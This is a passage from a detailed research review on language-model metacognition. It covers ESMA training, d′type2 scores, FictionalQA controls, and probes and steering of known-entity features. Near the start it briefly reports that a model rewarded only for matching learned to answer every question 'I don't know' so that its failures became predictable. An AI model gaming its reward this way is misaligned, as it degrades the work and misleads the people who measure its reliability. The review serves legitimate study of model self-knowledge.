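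The point for correctness is meant to stop the model from earning reward by failing predictably. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer every direct question with "I don't know", which made its failures easy to predict. With a smaller step size, it did not go this far and reached a d′type2 of 0.65, but its accuracy fell from 42.9% to 35.7%. Rewarding only correctness raised d′type2 only slightly, to 0.24.

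They also compared ESMA with three more common training methods. One was supervised fine-tuning on yes and no labels taken from the model's own successes, similar to the training behind P(IK). The other two, PPO and GRPO, are reinforcement learning methods, which make rewarded replies more probable. The table gives the results on TriviaQA.

| Training of Qwen2.5 1.5B | d′type2 | Accuracy | Yes to meta-questions |
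|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 0.20 | 42.9% | 53.8% |
| PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% | 40.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.40 | 38.8% | 22.5% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| ESMA | 0.93 | 41.9% | 37.9% |

ESMA clearly outperforms GRPO, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.29 for the difference. But GRPO still reached 0.70, so a large gain doesn't require an evolution strategy.

ESMA's gain comes from a lower false alarm rate, which falls from 50% to 23% after training, while the hit rate stays at 58%. Both rates are derived from the published figures. The model learned to say no to more of the questions it gets wrong, but it became no better at recognizing the ones it gets right.

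The reward doesn't depend on how the model arrives at its yes or no. If the model does better on questions about famous subjects, ESMA will reward it for saying yes to those questions. Park and colleagues raise a similar worry, that the model could learn that it is more reliable on questions about actors than about historical events. A high score on trivia after ESMA could therefore come from a rule ESMA taught the model about which kinds of questions to say yes to.

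### Where the invented facts come from

The invented facts come from a dataset that Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, built to study how language models memorize. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write everything in stages:

1. It wrote short premises for fictional events. The prompts supplied unusual words and a year for each premise, to keep the premises different from one another.
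2. It expanded each premise into an outline that listed people, places and other details.
3. From each outline it wrote documents in five styles: news article, social media feed, encyclopedia entry, corporate document and blog post.
4. For each document it wrote questions with answers.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted text that resembles ordinary web pages, so they avoided science fiction and fantasy. To check whether a reader could guess the answers, they had GPT-4o try each question once with the source document and once without it, and marked the questions it could not answer without the document.

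Qwen2.5 was released in September 2024 and the dataset appeared in June 2025, so the model's pretraining can't have included these events or any discussion of who knows about them. The model's accuracy before it learned the facts supports this. It got 1.45% of the direct questions right, which Park and colleagues attribute to accidental matches with answers made of generic words.

However, pretraining covered many questions of the same kind, and the invented events in FictionalQA resemble one another. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two thirds of the events and gave it multiple-choice questions about all of them. Its accuracy rose almost as much on the events it had never read about as on the others. They could not separate what the model had learned about particular facts from what it had learned about the style of the fiction. They also found many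 duplicate questions in the dataset. Leaving part of FictionalQA out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that this part is new to the model.

### The result

Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model for ten passes over half of the question-answer pairs in FictionalQA. They then applied ESMA using only TriviaQA questions, so the model was never trained on meta-questions about the fiction.

| Stage | Accuracy | Raw alignment | d′type2 |
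|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.45% | 76.18% | 0.23 |
| After learning half of the pairs | 51.64% | 53.92% | 0.20 |
| After ESMA on trivia | 51.09% | 48.97% | 0.65 |

Learning the facts raised accuracy by 50 points but did not change d′type2. ESMA then raised d′type2 to 0.65 with almost no loss of accuracy. Park and colleagues conclude that ESMA makes the model refer to its internal states when it answers meta-questions, and they present the experiment as a way to rule out cue familiarity.

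There is no other method to compare ESMA with. Applying PPO or GRPO to a model that had learned the fiction reduced its accuracy on the fiction to nearly zero before its yes and no answers improved measurably. A model that has forgotten the facts can't show whether it knows that it knows them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the gain depends on ESMA or would follow from any training on meta-questions that didn't erase the new facts.

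The model as released scored 0.23 without knowing any of the facts, so a score of this size means little. In a test of 1,000 questions, this model would get 14 or 15 right, all by accident. A hit rate calculated from so few answers is unreliable, and one fewer yes among them would lower d′type2 from 0.23 to about 0.03. The score could also reflect a real effect, if questions with generic answers are both easier to get right by accident and more likely to get a yes. Neither explanation involves any knowledge of the events. After learning half of the facts, the model scored 0.20, so its yes and no answers were no better a guide to its successes than when it knew nothing.

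### How often the trained model says yes

Park and colleagues don't report how often the model says yes to meta-questions about the fiction, but the three published columns determine it. With accuracy a, hit rate h and false alarm rate f,

$$\text{raw alignment} = a\,h + (1-a)(1-f)$$

Since d′type2 fixes the distance between the normal scores of h and f, we can calculate both rates. The figures below come from this calculation and do not appear in the paper.

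As released, the model says yes to about 23% of the questions. After learning half of the pairs, it says yes to between 46% and 78%. This range is wide because the equation has two solutions within it, and rounding makes both imprecise. After ESMA, the model says yes to about 0.07% of the questions. Its published raw alignment of 48.97% is close to the 48.91% that a model with the same accuracy, 51.09%, would get by always saying no.

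The trained model can thus answer half of the questions correctly, yet it answers no for nearly all of them when asked whether it knows the answer. Out of 10,000 questions, it would answer yes for six or seven of the 5,109 it gets right and perhaps one of the 4,891 it gets wrong. The score of 0.65 depends on these few yes answers. With two more on questions the model gets wrong, the score would fall to about 0.26, and with none on those questions it would be infinite.

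ESMA's effect looks different when measured by its own reward. Each question gives one point for accuracy and one for alignment, so the average reward per question is accuracy plus raw alignment. ESMA raised this average from 0.96 to 1.11 on trivia, but on the fiction it fell from 1.06 to 1.00, the same as a model would earn by always saying no. A model that knew which of the facts it had learned would earn 1.51.

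The published figures may contain a mistake. For example, if the table swapped the raw alignment values in its last two rows, the model would say yes to about 2% of the questions before ESMA and about 9% after it. Its hit rate after ESMA would be 13.7% and its false alarm rate 4.1%. The model would then have a real ability to tell which questions it can answer, based on hundreds of yes answers in a test of 10,000 questions, and the average reward would rise with training, as expected. But even then, the trained model would say no to 86% of the questions it answers correctly. On trivia, it says no to 42% of them.

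The model may say no so often because ESMA taught it, on trivia, to say no when a name is obscure. All the names in FictionalQA are obscure, so a model following this rule would say no to nearly everything, including the facts it had just learned. A learned rule about fame predicts this result for facts taught after pretraining. The evidence for this explanation is thin, though, because the ESMA-trained model says yes too often on other material. By the same calculation, it says yes to about 97% of trivia questions in Chinese, of which it gets 6% right. Its threshold for saying yes may be unstable on material unlike its training questions.

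If the rows are in the right order, the rise in yes answers before ESMA has a simpler explanation. The model had been trained for up to thousands of steps on questions that were always followed by a confident answer, never by "I don't know". *Don't Make It Up* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) warns that fine-tuning on new knowledge can destroy the ability to express uncertainty that developers instilled in a model earlier in training. A general shift toward yes would raise the hit rate and the false alarm rate together and leave d′type2 flat, as it was here. Greater familiarity with the style and subjects of the fiction would have the same effect.

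### Explanations that the design can exclude

A larger or corrected test might still confirm that d′type2 rises to 0.65. That would rule out memorized pairs as the explanation, since no pretraining text paired these questions with a yes or a no. It would also count against a rule about fame, because none of the events is famous. It might count against other rules about questions, and against cue familiarity, depending on which questions the test included.

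The meta-question repeats the direct question word for word, so a model that has seen half of these questions ten times could say yes only because it recognizes the wording.

Park and colleagues don't state in the paper or its appendix whether they tested the model on the taught half of FictionalQA, the other half or both. The reported accuracy of 51.64% suggests both. If the model had learned the taught half perfectly and still got 1.45% of the rest right, its overall accuracy would be 50.7%, and duplicate questions could account for the difference. If the test used only the taught half, the model would have learned just half of the answers in ten passes, which is possible but low. If it used only the other half, the model would have had to answer half of the questions without training on them. This is an inference from a single number, and their published code should settle it.

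The table shows why it matters. It assumes that they divided the pairs at random.

| Questions in the test | A rule about kinds of question | Familiar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves | Can't distinguish taught from untaught questions | Predicts a high score |
| Taught half only | Could score if some kinds of fact are easier to learn | Predicts little, since the model saw every question equally often |
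| Untaught half only | Could score if some kinds of answer are easier to guess | Predicts little, except for duplicates of taught questions |

No choice of test questions excludes every alternative explanation. If the test uses both halves, as is likely, the design is good at excluding the possibility that the model follows rules about kinds of question, but bad at excluding cue familiarity, which it was meant to rule out. The model has seen the wording of every question whose answer it learned, so familiarity with the wording and retrieval of the answer predict the same replies.

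There is some evidence against the simplest version of this objection, which is that the model already said yes to wording it recognized before ESMA. If it had, its d′type2 should have jumped once it had learned half of the pairs, but it stayed at 0.20. ESMA could still have taught the model to use familiarity, because trivia questions with familiar names and phrases are more often ones it can answer, so ESMA would reward it for saying yes to them. The model could then do the same with the fiction without ever having seen a meta-question about it. ESMA could also have taught it to base its yes or no on whether it can retrieve the answer. It wasn't doing that before ESMA either, since it could produce half of the answers and its yes and no still didn't follow them.

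Whichever half was used, another test would help show whether the model relies on rules about kinds of question, and it would take little extra work. Researchers could apply ESMA to a copy of the model that had never learned the fiction, ask it the same meta-questions, and compare its yes and no answers with the successes of the model that had learned it. If the untaught copy's answers predicted those successes just as well, the information would have to come from the questions, because the copy would have no other source for it.

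### Varying the question and the answer separately

Distinguishing familiar wording from retrieval takes an experiment in which some questions are familiar but have no known answer, and some answers are known although the question is new. The dataset of Kirchenbauer and colleagues is suited to this because it contains documents as well as questions. Documents could teach the answers, while the questions could appear on quiz sheets that never give an answer. This produces four groups of facts:

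| Group | Question on a quiz sheet | Answer in the documents | Familiar wording predicts | Retrieval predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | No | No | No | No |

If Park and colleagues' test used both halves, it compared groups like A and D, where the two explanations agree. Suppose a model answers every question correctly in groups A and C and none in B and D, and says yes whenever it recognizes the wording. In a test of A and D alone, it scores perfectly, with a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 0%. In a test of all four groups at equal size, both rates are 50%, so d′type2 is zero.

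A real model might well use both kinds of information, and the four groups would show how much of each. Say it answers yes to 90% of the questions in A, 60% in B, 50% in C and 10% in D. Then teaching the answer adds 30 points when the wording is familiar and 40 when it isn't, and neither increase can come from the wording. Familiar wording adds 40 to 50 points in its turn. With the same assumption about right and wrong answers, d′type2 would be 0.91 over all four groups, whereas A and D alone would give 2.56. (All of these numbers are invented.)

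Names are cues too, so they should appear equally often in the training text for all four groups. Researchers could achieve this by drawing all four groups from the same events and deleting only the sentences that give the answers for B and D. GPT-4o could then try those questions with the edited documents, as it did for the original dataset, to confirm that the answers can't be worked out from what remains. The trained model might still guess some answers from the style of the fiction, so the analysis should use the questions it actually answers correctly rather than assume it fails on all of B and D.

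Some facts are easier to learn than others. To prevent this from favoring one group, researchers could train four copies of the model and rotate the facts so that each fact is in a different group for each copy. Across the four copies, every group would contain the same facts, so a difference between the groups would have to come from the training.

The model also has to learn enough from documents to answer questions it has never seen, which is harder than learning question-answer pairs. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that larger models did this better and that varied documents worked better than the outlines, even though the models memorized the outlines almost completely. They limited the fiction to 5% of the training text and filled the rest with ordinary web pages, because at 50% or 100% the models appeared to memorize the fiction word for word without generalizing from it. A model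 with 1.5 billion parameters might learn too little from documents for groups C and D to differ.

Another way to separate familiarity from retrieval uses a known weakness of language models. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". A model that has read "The harbormaster of Lanmere is Odile Varga" many times may be able to name the harbormaster when asked about Lanmere, yet fail when asked what post Odile Varga holds. The names are equally familiar in both cases, and the model has read the fact. If asked whether it knows each answer, a model that relies on familiar names should say yes both times, while one that relies on retrieval should say yes only for the question it can answer.

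### Asking for everything the model knows

Few experiments so far have taught a model new facts and then asked it about its own knowledge, and such experiments don't have to use yes-or-no answers. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, trained models on diary entries by invented people, then asked them to recall everything a given person had written. They checked whether a model produced too many entries, too few, or the right number. Every kind of model they tested recalled the right number once it was large enough, though some kinds had to be larger than others.

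This task avoids several problems of the FictionalQA control. A model couldn't have learned from pretraining how many entries an invented person had written, and only the name changes between requests, so the rest of the wording provides no clues. A tendency to say yes or no can't affect the results. Familiarity could still help, because the name of someone who wrote eight entries may appear more often in the training text than that of someone who wrote two.

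Stopping at the right point may not require any knowledge about knowledge. A model could recall one entry after another and stop when no further entry was more probable than the end of the list, without representing how many it had stored, much as a person reciting the alphabet stops at Z. To answer a meta-question, a model has to judge what it knows before it has produced any of it. Researchers could test for this by asking the same models, before any recall, how many entries a person wrote, with every name appearing equally often in the training text. A model that only recalls until it runs out would have no basis for its estimate, even if it could list every entry correctly.

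## Evidence from inside the model: familiar names and retrievable facts

Familiarity and retrieval often both lead a model to say yes when asked whether it knows something, so its replies may not reveal which one produced the answer. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can also read the numbers it computes while processing a question, and change them to see whether the reply changes.

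Nearly everyone has heard of the basketball player Michael Jordan, but few people know that he was born at Cumberland Hospital in Brooklyn. When a model is asked whether it knows the answer to "In which hospital was Michael Jordan born?", some signal inside it might make it more likely to say yes. The table shows the reply to expect if that signal depends on the name, the question as a whole, or the stored fact.

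| What the signal follows | Jordan's sport | His hospital, if the model stored it | His hospital, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The question (yes if the answer is common knowledge) | Yes | No | No |
| The stored fact | Yes | Yes | No |

In its simplest form, cue familiarity is a signal that depends on the name. Texts rarely mention the hospital where someone was born, so a model could learn a rule from them that produces a signal that depends on the question. Only a signal that depends on the stored fact would differ between a model that has learned that the person was born at Cumberland Hospital and one that hasn't.

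### Reading a signal and changing it

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, from that token and the text before it. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on these lists. They label many examples as known or unknown, and training finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for known examples and low for unknown ones.

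A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each list of activations by adding together a few patterns from a collection of thousands. Many of these patterns, called features, correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or a tone of doubt.

If a probe can tell known from unknown examples, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it when it replies. The information could be a by-product that no later step depends on. A stronger test is steering, which changes the signal while the model is running. Researchers take the activations x, add a multiple α of the feature's direction d, and let the model continue from the result:

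$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

If the reply changes, and adding random features at the same strength doesn't have this effect, the reply depends on something the feature captures.

Srinivas and colleagues found that probes could distinguish real names from invented ones inside Pythia models, but that this signal did not make the models more cautious. They trained the probes on models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the AUROC was over 0.90 for those above 2 billion. Another probe could predict whether a model was about to complete a sentence with something specific, such as "Victoria", or something general, such as "a region in Australia". But the models strongly preferred specific completions even for invented people, for whom only a general one could be correct. Pythia models have only been pretrained, so they have not been trained to hold back when a name is unfamiliar.

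This experiment labels names rather than facts, so a real person counts as known even if the model can't recall anything about them, and questions about Jordan's sport and hospital would get the same label. The probes did worst on questions about where people were born or died. Srinivas and colleagues suggest this is because the invented names for these questions turned up most often in the pretraining text. If so, the signal varies with how often a name occurs, as cue familiarity predicts.

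### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, went further by steering the signal they found. They worked mainly with Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and searched for the relevant features in four steps:

1. They took about 35,000 basketball players, movies, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete statements about them, such as where a player was born.
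2. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.
3. For each feature, they calculated the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown names. They read the activations at the last token of the name.
4. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, so that it had to work for players, movies, cities and songs alike.

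The same search in reverse gave them a feature for unknown names. It is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", so it responds to small changes that turn a famous name into a new one. They also tested both features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-name feature was active more often and the known-name feature less often.

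Both features came from the base model, but Ferrando and colleagues tested them on the chat version, which had been fine-tuned to decline some questions. They asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names in each category. When they increased the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every question. When they altered the parameters so that the model could no longer produce this feature, it declined far less often. Increasing the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could lead the model to invent an answer, as it did for a question about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown that the unmodified model had declined.

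These effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were also around twice the usual size of the activations at those layers. Ferrando and colleagues compared the results with steering along ten random features at the same strength, which makes it unlikely that any large disturbance would have the same effect. But the experiment doesn't establish how much the features contribute at their normal strength.

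One of their tests comes close to a meta-question. They asked the model "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", repeated the question with other names and categories, and measured how much more probable "yes" was than "no". The unmodified model leaned toward yes even for unknown names. Increasing the known-name feature made it lean only slightly further toward yes, and increasing the unknown-name feature on known names made it lean less toward yes. So the name signal affects what the model says about its own knowledge.

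However, this question is about whether the model knows a player, not whether it knows a fact about him. Someone who recognizes Michael Jordan's name can truthfully say they know the player without being able to name the hospital where he was born.

The features respond to names. The known-name feature is active on "12 Angry Men" in the sentence "I just watched the movie 12 Angry Men", which doesn't ask for any attribute of the film. Its activation there can't depend on which attribute someone might ask about later. The labels don't separate attributes either, because a name counted as known if the model got two attributes right, even if it got others wrong.

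Recognition also affects retrieval. Language models use a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some attention components extract facts about a name. When Ferrando and colleagues increased the unknown-name feature, these components attended less to the name, even for known names. They attended more when the known-name feature was increased. Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed a similar order for people, in which familiarity with a subject prompts a search of memory. Familiarity and retrieval may therefore be two stages of one process in the model, which would make it hard to change one without affecting the other.

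Ferrando and colleagues found another feature by comparing questions a chat model answered correctly with questions it got wrong, excluding those it declined. They read the feature between the question and the answer, so it could depend on the attribute as well as the name. In an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown things. They used the feature only as a classifier, so the result shows only that the signal can be read from the model, and the signal could reflect how hard a question is for anyone.

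### When recognizing a name leads to an invented answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how features in the model influence one another to produce a reply, and found a group of features that is active by default and makes the model say it doesn't have enough information. Features for known names suppress this default when a question mentions someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, so the model answers. If the question is about the unknown "Michael Batkin", the default remains active and the model declines.

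The researchers then activated the features for a known answer, or suppressed those for an unknown name or for being unable to answer. With these changes, the model said fairly consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess. The researchers had not taught it anything about Batkin, so the signal that permits an answer can be active when there is no fact to retrieve.

The same error also happens without intervention. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes recognizes a name but has stored nothing else about the person. The known-name features can then suppress the default refusal, and the model generates a plausible but made-up answer. The question about Jordan's hospital carries a similar risk, since his name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal whether or not the model has stored the hospital.

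These results come from detailed study of a small number of prompts, and the method captures only part of the computation, even on short prompts. But the interventions support the main point that recognizing a name helps determine whether the model answers. They don't show what determines whether the model says yes or no to a meta-question, because declining to answer and saying "no, I don't know" are different replies.

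It is also unclear whether this mechanism counts as introspection. Like Comșa and Shanahan's definition, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* requires a model's description of its own state to be accurate and to depend causally on that state. It adds that this influence must not pass through text the model has already written, and that the model must internally represent the state as its own before or while describing it.

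The Batkin experiment shows that the known-answer signal can change while what the model has stored stays the same. A yes based on this signal therefore need not be introspection about the fact. The last condition would be hard to establish even for a report such as "I recognize this name". A feature that is active on famous names might represent that Jordan is famous, which is a fact about Jordan, rather than that the model recognizes him.

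### Signals for single facts

Language models often know some facts about a subject but not others. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) collected facts about football players, movies, cities and songs, and found that this was true of Gemma 2 2B for 1,865 of 3,669 names. For these names, a signal that depends only on the name can't correctly indicate whether the model knows each fact.

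The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model could recall a particular attribute of a named entity. The probes read the model's activations at the end of an incomplete statement, such as "The director of the movie Inception is", before the model had produced any of the answer. At that point, the activations can depend on both the name and the attribute.

Tamoyan and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 models and four Pythia models on facts that were not in the probes' training data. The baseline is roughly the accuracy of always giving the more common label.

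| Model | Probe accuracy | Baseline | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 82.0% | 50.9% | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.9% | 56.4% | 0.903 |
| Pythia 70M | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.551 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 83.1% | 80.3% | 0.842 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 82.7% | 74.6% | 0.857 |
| Pythia 12B | 79.4% | 67.4% | 0.846 |

In the Pythia models, the gain over the baseline grows from zero at 70 million parameters to 12 points at 12 billion, mostly because the labels become more balanced, which lowers the baseline. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on this balance, hardly changes above 1.4 billion parameters. Probes on the untrained Pythia 1.4B did no better than the baseline, but they improved quickly early in the model's training and then leveled off.

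To see whether the signal survives changes in the surrounding text, Tamoyan and colleagues applied the probes for Gemma 2 2B to altered statements without training them again:

| Change to the statement | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0% |
| Single quotation marks around the name | 80.2% |
| Double quotation marks around the name | 79.7% |
| An unrelated sentence first | 79.1% |
| The same fact asked as a question first | 75.6% |
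| Example facts about different names first | 75.3% |
| Example facts about the same name first | 65.0% |

Punctuation and an irrelevant sentence make little difference, so the probes don't depend on the exact format. The largest drop comes from adding other facts about the same name. Tamoyan and colleagues think the extra text dilutes the signal. Another possibility, which they didn't test, is that the added facts make the name more familiar without providing the missing attribute. That would cause errors in a probe that relies partly on familiarity. The drop can't come only from the probes labeling every statement "known" more often, because the AUROC also fell, from 0.896 to 0.771.

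Context can also change a model's judgments in other ways. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) had 21 open models judge true statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", with and without 100 other statements in front. The models generally withdrew more of their correct judgments when the added statements were about made-up places such as Norminsk than when they were about well-known fictional places such as Bikini Bottom. With the made-up places, they often withdrew more than half. The models' stored facts were the same in every condition, so a test of whether a signal tracks those facts has to keep the surrounding text constant.

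The bigger problem for the fact-level probes is how "known" was defined. Tamoyan and colleagues labeled a fact as known if most tokens of the correct answer were among the model's 500 most probable tokens, and as forgotten if most were in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. A fact can therefore count as known even when the model gives the wrong answer. For a film's release year, the 500 most probable tokens would probably include any plausible year, or the digits that make it up, whether or not the model knew when the film came out. An obscure screenwriter's surname would be much less likely to appear among them.

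A probe could therefore score well just by recognizing which attribute the statement is about, much as a rule based on fame can reach a high d′type2. Tamoyan and colleagues removed some templates and attributes that created misleading patterns like this. But their baseline uses neither the attribute nor the name, so a probe that beats it may still be using only the separate effects of each. A stricter baseline would predict each label from the attribute and the name's fame.

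These results make it plausible that models carry information about single facts before they answer. The results don't establish whether this information influences the answer, and Tamoyan and colleagues say they don't know which parts of the model produce or use the information.

### Wrong answers that look like recall

A signal could follow retrieval closely and still be a poor guide to whether the model is right, because models also retrieve wrong answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use Barack Obama as an example. Text about him often mentions Chicago, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". The wrong answer comes from a real association with his name. (For comparison, they give "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct completion, but he taught there and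 studied elsewhere.)

They tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 statements of this form and sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the name. To measure this, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the rest of the statement and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. If the change exceeded the average for correct answers, they called the wrong answer associated, meaning it came from something the model had learned about the name. They called the others unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated wrong answers and 7,381 unassociated wrong answers.

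The associated wrong answers resembled the correct ones in most of the ways that Cheang and colleagues measured. Part of this resemblance follows from the method, since they sorted the answers by the flow of information from the name. But changing the activations at the name, or at the end of the statement, also had similar effects on both types of answer. The table shows how well different signals distinguished Llama's correct answers from each type of wrong answer, measured by AUROC.

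| Signal | Correct vs. associated wrong | Correct vs. unassociated wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the end of the statement | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views separate correct answers from unassociated wrong ones almost as well as the probes do, even though they aren't measured from the model. In that comparison, the probes could be detecting mostly how famous the subject is. They might also detect something else, but a high AUROC doesn't show that they do.

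Page views do no better than chance at separating the associated wrong answers from the correct ones, because both tend to be about famous subjects. The probe on the end of the statement still reaches 0.69, and 0.63 in Mistral. This is some evidence of information beyond fame, though the probe might again be detecting which attributes are hard. The signal is also too weak to identify most of the errors.

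Training a model to decline questions has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated wrong answers, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated wrong answers but only 28% of those that had led to associated wrong answers. It declined 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The training made it more cautious about unfamiliar subjects but didn't help it tell its right answers from its wrong ones on familiar subjects.

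Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something rather than whether the result is true. They didn't ask the models to report their own confidence, so this finding doesn't directly explain answers to meta-questions. But it complicates the contrast between cue familiarity and retrieval. A model might answer that it knows where Jordan was born because it strongly associates his name with a Chicago hospital. That answer would depend on the model's own state, and so count as self-access, but it would be wrong. A low d′type2 therefore doesn't show that a model has no access to its own state, because that state may not distinguish true associations from false ones.

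### Varying the name and the attribute together

To find out whether a signal follows the stored fact, researchers could cross names with attributes. Suppose a model can answer only two of these four questions:

| | Hospital of birth | First coach |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Can answer | Can't answer |
| LeBron James | Can't answer | Can answer |

Each name has one fact the model knows and one it doesn't, and so does each attribute. A signal that follows only the name or only the attribute would be right for half of the facts, no better than chance. Tamoyan and colleagues found many names about which a model knows some facts but not others, which should be enough to build large sets like this. Researchers would have to count a fact as known only if the model answers correctly, and they could also balance the sets by how famous the names are.

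A probe that succeeded on such a set might still be tracking the question rather than the stored fact, because pretraining text could mention Jordan's hospital more often than James's. Researchers could check this by training one copy of the model on edited documents that state where James was born, as in the quiz-sheet design, and another copy on the same documents without the answer. If the signal tracks the stored fact, it should rise more in the copy trained with the answer.

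The last step would be to steer the signal and ask the meta-question. If the model uses the signal to answer, lowering it for Jordan's hospital should change the reply from yes to no. Researchers would also have to ask the direct question under the same steering, because Ferrando and colleagues found that their features affect how the model retrieves facts. If the steered model could no longer name Cumberland Hospital, its "no" would be correct, and the steering would have changed what the model can retrieve as well as what it says it knows.

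## Whether the ability survives a change of wording, language or task

Researchers can also investigate where a model's yes or no comes from by changing how they ask, without looking inside the model. A model that has only learned how to answer one kind of meta-question should lose its discrimination when the format changes, while a model that uses information about its own knowledge should keep at least some. Park and colleagues tested this on models that had been trained with ESMA on only English trivia and one wording of the meta-question.

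### An option to say "I don't know"

In one test, Park and colleagues dropped the meta-question and asked only the direct question, telling the model to return "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They counted "I don't know" as a no and any other reply as a yes. For Qwen2.5 3B, ESMA training raised the alignment between these replies and the model's correctness from 59.88% to 78.07%, even though the training had never included the "I don't know" option.

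This gain is hard to interpret because the score rewards caution. "I don't know" is never a correct answer, so if Park and colleagues judged correctness on the same reply, as their description suggests, every "I don't know" counts as aligned, and a model that declined every question would score 100%. On this reading, the score is the share of correct answers plus the share of declined questions, and the figures below are calculated from that formula.

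| Qwen2.5 model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right, among questions answered | Right, without the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B as released | 38.2% | 14.1% | 47.7% | 44.5% | 42.9% |
| 1.5B after ESMA | 35.5% | 29.1% | 35.4% | 50.1% | 41.9% |
| 3B as released | 35.4% | 24.5% | 40.1% | 46.9% | 35.7% |
| 3B after ESMA | 40.9% | 37.2% | 21.9% | 65.1% | 51.2% |
| 7B as released | 49.5% | 10.5% | 40.0% | 55.4% | 50.4% |
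| 7B after ESMA | 56.9% | 9.9% | 33.2% | 63.1% | 60.7% |
| 14B as released | 54.5% | 30.3% | 15.2% | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| 14B after ESMA | 68.2% | 14.9% | 16.9% | 80.1% | 76.2% |

At 3B, about 13 of the 18 points gained come from declining more often and the rest from more correct answers. The last two columns would be about equal if the model declined at random, so the gap between them helps show whether it declines the right questions. At 1.5B, the gap grows from about 2 points to 8, so ESMA probably improved the choice of which questions to decline. At 3B it grows only from 11 to 14, although the model declines more often. At 7B it shrinks from 5 to 2, and the model declines nearly the same share of questions.

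A stricter measure counts a question only if the model's reply in the new format, its yes or no to the meta-question and the correctness of its original answer all agree. With training, the 3B model's score on this measure rose from 28.87% to 59.71%, above the 51.2% it would get by always saying yes and never declining. The trained models at the other three sizes also improved but scored below the best fixed strategy. The ability therefore carries over to the new format in some models, but this measure gives weaker evidence of that than the headline figure does.

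### New questions, new languages and science problems

Park and colleagues also kept the meta-question the same and tested the trained models, without further training, on different questions. They used three other collections of factual questions, translated questions from a multilingual collection called MKQA, and ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science problems that require some reasoning. The table gives d′type2 before and after ESMA.

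| Test questions | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for training) | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| FreebaseQA | 0.30 → 1.12 | 0.27 → 1.17 | 0.73 → 0.99 |
| NQ Open | 0.19 → 0.79 | 0.34 → 0.84 | 0.53 → 0.68 |
| WebQuestions | 0.39 → 0.66 | 0.19 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| MKQA, Chinese | 0.08 → 0.29 | 0.50 → 0.56 | not reported |
| MKQA, Korean | 0.27 → 0.42 | 0.26 → 0.38 | not reported |
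| MKQA, Spanish | 0.49 → 0.63 | 0.44 → 0.72 | not reported |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.08 → 0.22 | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.53 |

Every score rises with ESMA. The gains are largest on FreebaseQA, which is the mildest change because it also consists of trivia questions. Models trained with GRPO also improve on all three English collections, but by less.

The model's cut-off for saying yes carries over less well than its ability to tell questions it can answer from those it can't. After ESMA, the 3B model answers 51% of TriviaQA questions correctly and says yes to 51%. On NQ Open it answers only 23% correctly, but its published scores imply that it says yes to about 48%. A model that checked whether it could retrieve each answer should say yes less often when it can't answer most of the questions. Marking could explain part of the mismatch if the test counts some correct answers as wrong because they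 are worded differently.

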